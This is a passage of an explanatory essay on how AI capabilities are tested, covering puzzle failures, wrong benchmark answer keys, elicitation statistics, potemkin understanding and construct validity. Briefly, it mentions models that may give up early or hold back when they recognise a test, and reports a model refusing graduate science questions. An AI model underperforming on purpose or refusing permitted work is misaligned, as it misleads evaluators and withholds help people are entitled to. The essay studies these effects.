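A second objection is that long answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $m$ moves right with probability $p^m$. At 99% per move, it would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically no ten-disk puzzles. Its scores would collapse on larger puzzles even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

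To test whether unlucky sampling explained the failures, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero. It still collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of the puzzles with ordinary sampling. Unlucky sampling is therefore a poor explanation, but a model can also slip when the token it ranks highest is wrong. The position of the first mistake is more informative, because it should be about the same in any long solution if the model slips at a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, yet went wrong before the 50th move with twelve. Larger puzzles seem to have made it more prone to mistakes from the start, though with only 25 samples of each size this is far from certain.

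### Six pairs in a boat

In another of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with up to three pairs, and three people for larger ones. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that some of these puzzles were unsolvable. With six or more pairs, a boat for three can't get everyone across, so the best answer was to point this out. A model could pass SaliTrap by pointing out an impossibility, but here the simulator accepted only a list of moves, so a model that correctly refused to provide one could not succeed.

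Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, noting that six would need a boat that holds four. The correction barely changes their result, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after about four. Neither the token limit nor an accumulation of small slips plausibly explains a failure this early.

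Oddly, a model could make 31 correct moves in the five-disk puzzle but only four in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw fewer solved river crossings of this size in training because the web contains far fewer of them. If so, familiarity may also explain some of the success with five disks.

### Does writing a program count?

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The comment takes this as proof that their reasoning was intact, although it describes the tests as preliminary.

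However, a model could write the function from memory, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point about allowing tools in general. They compare the argument for tools to a student's complaint, during an integration exam, that software could do the integrals.

However, one of their own experiments supports part of the criticism. They put the algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but the scores didn't improve. If the models had been failing because they didn't know the method, this should have helped. The same thing happened in a puzzle about jumping checkers, which is less famous and has shorter solutions. The models' main problem in both puzzles was probably carrying out a long procedure accurately.

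Two solid results remain, and both show real limits. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred correct moves, even when given the method and enough room, and they failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. But the first result falls well short of showing that their reasoning was an illusion. Plenty of people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also lose their place in 255 moves, though Shojaee and colleagues report no human scores to show how many.

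### When the answer key is wrong

Unsolvable items also turn up in established tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model passes a problem if its code passes a set of test cases. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and the news site The Decoder report that at least 59.4% of these problems had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The share is probably lower among the problems that OpenAI didn't audit, because it chose to audit ones that models often failed.

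The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could pass by recalling a solution. A model could also be marked as failing when its solution was correct. OpenAI said that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

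The better a model is, the more likely it is that an apparent failure is caused by an error in the answer key. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong for five of them, so that right answers to those five count as failures. A model that answers half of the questions correctly will appear to fail about 52, and only two or three of those answers will be right. A model that answers 98% correctly will appear to fail about seven, and five of those answers will be right.

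The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. Even if 42% of those problems were faulty, the models were still failing sound problems that made up about half of the tier. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* With so few failures left, it makes sense to check each one by hand before drawing any conclusion from it.

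### What it means for a model to try

Even when a question is sound and the model has enough room to answer, it may refuse or follow some other instruction in the prompt instead of doing the task. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by counting only the cases in which the model tries. On their full definition, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably correct across questions whenever that output is best explained as being directed at the task. They describe such output as the model "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions.

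They also propose changing the question to check whether the model is trying. The output should change if the change matters to the task, and stay the same if it doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 24 replaces 23, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model whose user has told it to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, because it still outputs 57 when the sum is 58. A model following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. The tester discards answers like these and counts how many of the rest are correct.

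Applied strictly, this can credit a model with a capability it lacks. Suppose a model is given 100 long multiplications. It gets ten right however the question is worded, and for the other 90 it gives a different wrong answer each time the wording changes. Those 90 answers fail the second check, so they don't count as attempts. The remaining ten are all correct, so the model "reliably succeeds when it tries", even though it plainly can't do long multiplication.

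Harding and Sharadin do warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and readers could see the problem if the tester reported the 90 discarded answers. They also present the check as only one way to apply their definition. One could say that a wrong answer with about the right number of digits is best explained as a failed attempt at multiplication. That seems to me a correct reading of "best explained" in their definition, but it leaves the tester to judge what the model was doing.

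The check has a different problem with capabilities that consist of noticing something, because testing whether a model is trying is then almost the same as testing whether it succeeds. A model that overlooks the need to bring the car to a car wash will recommend walking both there and to a coffee shop next door. Its answer is the same for both errands, so by the first check it wasn't trying to work out what the errand required, and its failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability. But the question was meant to detect whether the model would overlook the car.

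The Tower of Hanoi is an easier case, because a model that makes 40 legal moves towards the goal before an illegal one was clearly attempting the puzzle. The models' shorter working on the largest puzzles is harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* mentions that the models may in some sense have registered that they couldn't finish and reduced their effort. If they did, their scores on those puzzles partly measure when they gave up.

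### How often is "reliably"?

Harding and Sharadin don't set a success rate that counts as reliable, and they think the rate depends on the capability. If the output is dangerous, for example, even one success may matter.

A success rate also combines how many tasks a model can solve with how reliably it solves them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the two using an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks four times each. The paper defines the floor as the share of tasks the model solves on every attempt, and the ceiling as the share it solves at least once. A model that always solves six tasks and never solves the other four has a floor and a ceiling of 60%. A model that solves nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four, has a floor of zero and a ceiling of 90%. Both could have succeeded on 24 of their 40 attempts. The first model seems unable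 to do four of the tasks, while the second can apparently do nine, but none reliably. The ceiling also depends on the number of attempts, since a model that solves a task only occasionally can easily fail it four times in a row.

Unreliable success can sometimes be turned into reliable success without changing the model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. If software asks it 25 times and returns the most common answer, that answer will be right at least 85% of the time, and with 101 attempts about 98%. Harding and Sharadin treat the sampling procedure as a background condition, so on their account this model may well have the capability, although a user who asks once will get a wrong answer two times in five. Voting doesn't help when the model usually makes the same mistake on a question.

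### Hints that contain the answer

The definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, so the tester is free to keep looking for a better prompt. With enough freedom, even a model that lacks the capability can pass. For example, if the prompt contains the answer to an addition problem and an instruction to repeat it, a model that can only copy will appear to add.

Using the same prompt for every question is usually safer than writing one for each question, because a fixed prompt can't be tailored to each answer. But it can still give away an answer that all the questions share, as the "yo be real" prompt would have done if every question had been nonsense.

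Giving a model a wrong hint can show what the hint contributes. Harding and Sharadin's version changes the 57 in the instruction to another number but keeps the addition problem the same. A model that is copying will give the new number, while a model that is adding will still answer 57 unless it follows the instruction.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which is about models that process images as well as text, builds this control into its definitions. Many tasks have prerequisites, which are smaller tasks that a model has to get right first. The paper measures

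$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a))$$

where $X = 1$ means that the model succeeds at the task, and $do(A = a)$ means that the experimenter has set what the model receives about the prerequisites. It may receive nothing, the correct results, or corrupted ones. The paper calls the three success rates natural, intrinsic and resilience capability.

In base 9, 47 plus 35 is 83. One prerequisite for working this out is knowing that 7 plus 5 is 13 in base 9. If a model fails without help but succeeds when the prompt supplies this fact, its trouble was with the prerequisite and it can do the rest. If it still fails, the trouble is probably in the remaining steps.

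Now suppose that the prompt wrongly states that 7 and 5 make 14. If a model scores lower across many such sums than it does without hints, the content of the hints is misleading it. If it scores higher even with false hints, they must be helping in some other way, perhaps by directing its attention to the carry. The particular wrong answer is also informative. A model that answers 84 has used the false fact and done everything else correctly, so its answer isn't evidence that it can't carry.

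A wrong hint isn't always possible. For example, an instruction to think about the requirements of a task has no false version. Researchers can instead control for the instruction's effect by using it on questions where the opposite answer is right. This would have exposed a model that passed SaliTrap by objecting to everything.

### One model, several scores

Much of what a model can do in a test now depends on the harness, the software around it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the harness as code that builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and tracks the state of the task, in a loop that runs without human help. A failure could come from any of these parts.

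The choice of harness can have a very large effect on a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context.

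The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, because the standard harness doesn't favour any company. The higher score is more relevant to what GPT-6 Astra can do. It shows that nearly all of the failures under the standard harness didn't come from a fixed limit in the model, since the same model succeeded under other conditions. Someone who had seen only the lower score might have concluded that the model couldn't do about a third of the test.

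One could object that the second score belongs to the model and the harness together. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, and suggest that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, the combination is better thought of as a new model. Running weaker models in the same harness would help to show how much the harness contributes to the score. If they also scored close to 100%, less of the score could be attributed to GPT-6 Astra.

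The software around a model can also hide a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output a model produces. Users of the system could never get such an output, but the model would still be able to generate it, and would do so if somebody removed the filter.

Scores also depend on how the results are analysed. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR reported a correction in March 2026 that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, though the models hadn't changed. In June it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, and described the figures as not robust. Anyone who claims that a model can't do tasks of a certain length needs to say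 which estimate they are using.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose that a tester has checked the answer key, allowed enough room, tried a good harness, and still never sees a success. There is a simple limit on what this shows about the conditions tested. If the model's true success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

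as the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses this rule to decide when a task is effectively impossible for a model. After 128 failures in a row, the true rate could still be about 2.3%. With the 25 samples that Shojaee and colleagues took of each puzzle, it could be about 11%, so a score of zero there is compatible with occasional success.

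This limit applies only to the prompt and settings that the tester used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 car wash runs in the role of an expert adviser. A tester using the rule would have put its success rate under that prompt at no more than about 14%, yet the model usually succeeded once Jo added the four-step method. More runs with the first prompt would have made the tester more confident about that prompt, but would not have shown how the model performed with the method added.

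Failed elicitation is still evidence of absence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let $e$ be the probability that a search for better prompts and settings would bring out the capability if the model had it. If the search fails,

$$\frac{P(\text{has it} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{lacks it} \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{has it})}{P(\text{lacks it})} \times (1 - e)$$

assuming that a model without the capability always fails. Suppose that we start out undecided and think the search had an 80% chance of working. The odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 5, which leaves a 17% chance that the model has the capability. A second search with the same chance of success, using quite different methods, would bring this down to about 4%. If the second team merely tried the same prompts again, the figure would hardly move. It reaches zero only if $e$ is exactly 1, which would require a search that couldn't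 miss.

The hard part is estimating $e$. One way is to try the same methods on tasks the model is known to manage under some conditions and see how often they succeed. If a tester's usual prompts would have missed the car wash answer, a failure with those prompts on a new question deserves less weight. A model may also recognise a test or hold back, and then $e$ could be much lower than it seems.

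Further training can elicit more from a model than prompting can, but it can also teach the model something new. Success after training is therefore weaker evidence than success after prompting that the model already had the capability, especially if the training examples resembled the test. If the model still fails after extensive training, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than failure after a few prompts, because the attempt to elicit it was more thorough.

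A mathematical argument can occasionally show that a model lacks a capability, which failures can't do. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many problems that require a series of steps if they have to answer immediately. No prompt can overcome this limit unless it lets the model work through the problem before answering. The same work shows that each token of working extends what the model can compute, so the proof doesn't apply to models that can write out their working first.

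## Does passing an exam show that a model understands?

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and he was often right even when a stranger asked the question. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published experiments that explained how. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, and rarely right when the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight. Without realising it, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and moved their heads when the count reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement.

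Hans's shortcut was to watch the questioner, which worked at every show because every questioner knew the answer. Asking him another thousand sums in the same way would only have strengthened the impression that he could do arithmetic. Pfungst exposed the shortcut by removing the cue it depended on.

### A tree through the roof

Computer scientists proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense that would be hard to pass by a trick. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 Science News article by Ananya, gives an example. In one sentence, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" removed. The second sentence changes only the last word, so that the owner has to get "it" repaired. "It" is the tree in the first sentence and the roof in the second. Grammar doesn't show which is meant,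 so the solver apparently has to know something about trees and roofs.

Language models did well on the test anyway, and one of them, RoBERTa, has scored more than 80%. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program could pick the more common pairing and ignore the storm. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences so that they no longer made sense. A person could only have guessed, with a 50% chance of being right, but RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time.

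A program would score 60% if it could answer a fifth of the questions from cues and guessed the rest. To reach 80% on the full test, it would have to get three quarters of the remaining questions right. On these figures, the cues that survived in the nonsense sentences explain about a third of RoBERTa's lead over guessing. The rest could come from common sense or from other cues that the alterations destroyed.

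A 2019 study had already found these cues. That year, another group released WinoGrande, with more than 43,000 sentences and an algorithm to filter out those containing such cues. Models have since done well on WinoGrande too. Elazar thinks both tests measure whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, which is a small part of common sense.

A model can also pass an exam because it has trained on the questions. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known tests, BIG-bench and DROP. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model has already seen a test.

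Memorised answers are easier to expose than shortcuts, because they fail on new questions of the same kind, whereas a shortcut keeps working until someone removes the cue it relies on. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found clear evidence of memorisation when they trained GPT-3 on most of the multiplication problems up to four digits by two. The model was almost perfect on problems it had trained on and did poorly on others. They also found that it sometimes reached the correct product through completely wrong working, so an exam that marked only the final answer would have given it credit for multiplication it hadn't done.

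### Two poems that test for haiku

Teachers can't ask every possible question, but we generally trust a well-designed exam to show that a student understands the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why exams can show this for people but might not for language models.

One explanation for why exams work for people is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. If a haiku is defined as three lines of five, seven and five syllables, someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single question can reveal the mistake. An exam therefore only has to catch the mistakes that people make.

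The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a poem, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions such that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

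In words, a person can get all of the questions right only if they understand the concept.

Suppose that people misunderstand haiku in only three ways, and that we ask them whether each of two poems is a haiku. One is about a traffic jam and has the right syllable count. The other is about snow and has one syllable too many in its middle line. Neither contains a question mark.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Traffic jam (5-7-5) | Snow (5-8-5) |
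|---|---|---|
| Correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Human mistake: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| Human mistake: any three short lines | Haiku | Haiku |
| Human mistake: 5-7-5, but only about nature | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |
| Inhuman mistake: 5-7-5, but never with a question mark | Haiku | Not a haiku |

The two poems are a keystone set for people because every human mistake in the table leads to at least one wrong answer. Neither poem would be enough alone. But a system with the inhuman interpretation passes, then rejects every haiku that asks a question. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Each haiku the system wrongly rejects is a "potemkin".

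If $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that language models might have, then by definition a keystone set for people is also valid for models when $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim that human exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, but this doesn't follow. A model that interpreted "haiku" as a forty-line poem would be making a mistake people don't make, but the traffic jam poem would still reveal it. An exam is invalid only if some model can misunderstand the concept and still pass, and finding out how often that happens requires an experiment.

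### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices), and eleven were psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

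The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined. They classified examples, generated new ones under constraints, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In an editing task on haiku, a model might have to supply the missing part of a poem.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked separately, it appeared to recognise that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. The second and fourth lines ended in "frost" and "lost", which sound quite like "soft", so GPT-4o may have been matching the wrong lines.

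The potemkin rate is meant to show how often models fail to use a concept they can define. For classification, where a coin flip would be right half of the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

A rate of 1 therefore means that the model did no better than chance. They didn't double the figures for generating and editing.

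| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The models got nearly three quarters of the classifications right. The 0.55 figure is twice their error rate. Doubling is a reasonable way to allow for lucky guesses, but it is easy to misread 0.55 as the share they got wrong.

The results also varied widely by subject. Averaged over the seven models, 71% of the generated examples were wrong in game theory, 40% in literature and 16% in psychology. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory item. These tasks could be hard even for someone who understood the concept. One was to construct a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose the first action with a specified probability, which takes some algebra. Another was to construct a three-by-three payoff table with no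 repeated numbers and a specified number of outcomes that no player could improve on without making another worse off.

In the literary tasks, a model might have to write a haiku about friendship that contained the word "gravity" and no pronouns. If it used a pronoun, it would fail even if it understood haiku. Each model also produced only one example per concept, so it could fail because of one unlucky sample.

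### Grading its own answers

Someone who thinks haiku follow a 5-8-5 pattern is wrong but consistent. To test the models' consistency, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each item fitted the concept. They doubled the share of disagreements, as they had for classification, and got an average of 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 was no better overall at using the concepts.

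A second, automated procedure works on any subject. It begins with a question from MMLU, a set of some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and also writes a subtly wrong answer to each. The same model then grades the answers in separate queries. It should accept the answers it wrote as correct and reject those it wrote as wrong, and any other grade counts as a potemkin.

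In the published example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. Claude answered that the two were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it. The grading was mistaken, because the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins.

The average rate was 0.62. This figure is also doubled, so about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on potemkins. When the grader rejects an answer, either the answer was right and the grader misunderstood something, or it was wrong and the model misunderstood something when it answered. The rate doesn't count mistakes the grader misses, so the true rate should be higher.

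The argument leaves out other causes of an unexpected grade. A model might try to put an error into an answer, fail, and then correctly accept the answer. The grader also had instructions to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct, so it might reject a right answer for a minor flaw in the explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself about its own examples only 1.5% of the time, but 33% of its grades in the automated procedure were unexpected. The difference is so large that I suspect the procedure partly measures something else.

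### Can people use what they can define?

Many students can recite the definition of iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it. If such gaps are common, a definition was never a keystone for people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it may be failing the way people do. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on the tasks. To argue that the tasks weren't too hard, they show mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make. Some of these examples are convincing, but Mancoridis and colleagues chose them to illustrate the point. Since 28.5% of people got the car wash question wrong, it would be rash to guess how people would do on these tasks.

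Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a definition alone may be too weak a keystone. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which also required several correct classifications, and found that models which passed were only slightly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. If this means getting all ten right, the standard is severe, because a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

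Some of the answer keys are also debatable. To test psychological biases, Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists decided by majority whether each post showed a particular bias. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend is secretive about her phone. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether this shows "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other people are more selfish than oneself. The models got about 35% of these classifications wrong, compared with 21% in game theory, where the answers are mathematical.

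The experiment gives good evidence that, for these seven models, a correct definition was a poor guide to whether the model could use the concept. Even in game theory, where the answer key is hardest to dispute, the models got about one classification in five wrong. The experiment doesn't establish that the models misunderstood concepts in ways that people never do, but whether a person might have made the same mistakes matters little to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a model.

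### Have newer models closed the gap?

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full test on 2026 models. The closest study is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which has the same first author as the potemkin paper. It tested the self-consistency of ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging whether their own examples fitted a concept and 0.67 when judging their non-examples.

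Subtracting these scores from 1 converts them to the earlier scale, giving 0.11 for examples and 0.33 for non-examples. The average is 0.22, the same as the 2025 figure. This isn't a fair measure of progress, because the concepts and prompts were different and the ten models include GPT-4o. But GPT-5.2 scores about 0.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.18, so there is little reason to think the problem had gone away by the end of 2025.

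In another of their tests, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Either it left a right answer among the other options, or it failed to recognise that "none of the above" was correct.

Consistency alone isn't a sign of understanding. Someone who believes that haiku have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern can apply that belief consistently and still be wrong. A model could also agree with itself by approving of everything. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. But they compared only ten models, and within a single model, consistency about a concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

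Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, more directly measured the gap between knowing something and using it. They asked several questions about each story. For example, if a shopper takes a sealed carton of spoiled milk to the till, they might ask separately whether she knows the milk is spoiled and whether she will pay or complain. On questions like these, Llama-3.1-8B identified what people knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time.

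The model scored below the 50% that guessing between two answers would have given, so it must have been following something that misled it. It may have predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do. A reminder of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues caution that such an improvement doesn't prove that the model had the necessary knowledge all along. They tested only small models that were already old by 2026.

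Studies of larger recent models suggest that the gap has narrowed, though they measure it in different ways. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights, and a judge model scored how well they understood each person's situation and how well they reasoned about what the person could do in it. All 15 scored lower on the reasoning, by 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, 12–13% for the next three models, and 28–37% for the four weakest. Some drop would be unsurprising even in people, because reasoning about someone's options may be harder than describing their situation, or the judge may have scored the reasoning more strictly.

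*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares a model's ability to judge acceptable answers with its ability to list them all. The strongest commercial models it tested did almost equally well at both on some of the simplest tasks, but a large gap remained on code.

Results can also change quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with exceptions nested inside exceptions, which are common in legislation. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right (90%). A prompt designed to fix the errors reduced its accuracy to 65%, mostly by making it find exceptions that didn't apply. When the test was repeated in April under the same model name, most of the original errors had disappeared.

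*The Grounding Gap* (2026) also offers some direct evidence about whether models and people have the same concepts. It repeated, with 21 models, experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned feelings and other inner states less often than people did. Their answers were much more like one another's than like people's, and larger models were no closer to people. This makes it less safe to assume that $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. But listing different properties isn't a mistake, and the models showed a reasonable grasp of the same categories when they rated concepts instead.

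### What a perfect score proves

An exam score is still evidence of how well a model answers questions of the same kind. Suppose a model answers 300 questions drawn at random from a large collection and gets them all right. The $3/n$ rule that puts an upper bound on a model's success rate after a run of failures also puts one on its error rate after a run of successes. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model gets fewer than about 1% of the questions in that collection wrong.

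The bound holds whether the model understands the subject or uses a shortcut. An exam could have given a similar bound for Clever Hans, on sums asked by people who knew the answer and stood where he could see them. The bound doesn't hold if the model trained on the 300 questions, because its score on them would then be a poor guide to its score on the rest of the collection.

An error rate measured on one kind of question doesn't apply to other kinds. GPT-4 got all 1,000 of Wu and colleagues' base-10 sums right, which puts its error rate on such sums below about 0.3%, but it got more than three quarters of the base-9 sums wrong.

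Even within the collection, a system can get a perfect score despite failing every time on something rare. Suppose one poem in 500 is a haiku containing a question mark, and consider the system that rejects all such haiku. A random sample of 300 poems has a 55% chance of containing none of them, in which case the system could get a perfect score. Someone who suspected the problem could expose it by testing the system on one such haiku.

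### Do benchmarks measure what they are named after?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are often named after abilities like "reasoning" or "common sense", but a score shows only how a model did on the questions, so the name needs separate justification. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

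In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 32% included a comparison with people. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately well, so these percentages are approximate.

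Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, which the bound requires. More than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could solve similar problems with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues also recommend separately testing auxiliary demands, such as a strict answer format.

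Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that combining several flawed tests of mathematics should give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them. Combining tests helps when their flaws are unrelated, such as mistakes in different answer keys. If models have trained on all of the tests, though, every score is too high, and combining them doesn't correct that.

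Kearns also found that the usual statistical method for extracting abilities from many scores tends to produce a stand-in for model size. Bigger models do better at almost everything, so a single factor explains most of the differences between models. He proposes a method that accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method. This is evidence that his method measures something more general than performance on particular tests, though his data come from a public leaderboard and not from the leading commercial models.

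A benchmark score can depend on how the tester treats refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a test by Vals AI. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, the software passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. When refusals were counted as wrong answers instead, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

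The difference means that Claude Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions. Claude Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62% of them itself and got at least 89% of those right. Its accuracy on the rest, which set off its safety restrictions, is unknown. Those questions probably differ in subject from the ones it answered, so the 89% may not apply to them.

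## How can a world model be tested when the true rules are known?

Many of the exam results were hard to interpret because experts could dispute the answer keys, or because a model might have trained on the questions. A tester can avoid both problems by using a world with complete, explicit rules, such as chess. A short program can mark any answer and generate as many new positions as the tester wants. It can also detect when two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, which allows a stricter comparison than an exam.

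The obvious test, counting how often a model's next move is legal across many histories, can be misleading because a model can score well without keeping track of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this with a simple game in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, and any column is a legal choice until it is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a player who picks at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

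### A street with five corners

An imaginary street has five corners, numbered from west to east, and no side streets. A walker starts at corner 1 and moves one corner east or west each turn.

| Walker's history | Now at corner | Legal next turns | Can the walker go east twice more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | 3 | East or west | Yes |
| East, east, east, west | 3 | East or west | Yes |
| East, east, east | 4 | East or west | No |

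A system that counts the easts and ignores the wests places the walker at corner 4 after "east, east, east, west". That is wrong, but any move it makes next will be legal, so the mistake shows only over two turns. The system allows "east, east" after the history in the top row and forbids it after the history in the middle row, although both end at corner 3. It also treats the middle and bottom rows alike, although they end at different corners.

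The general rule is

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \iff L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

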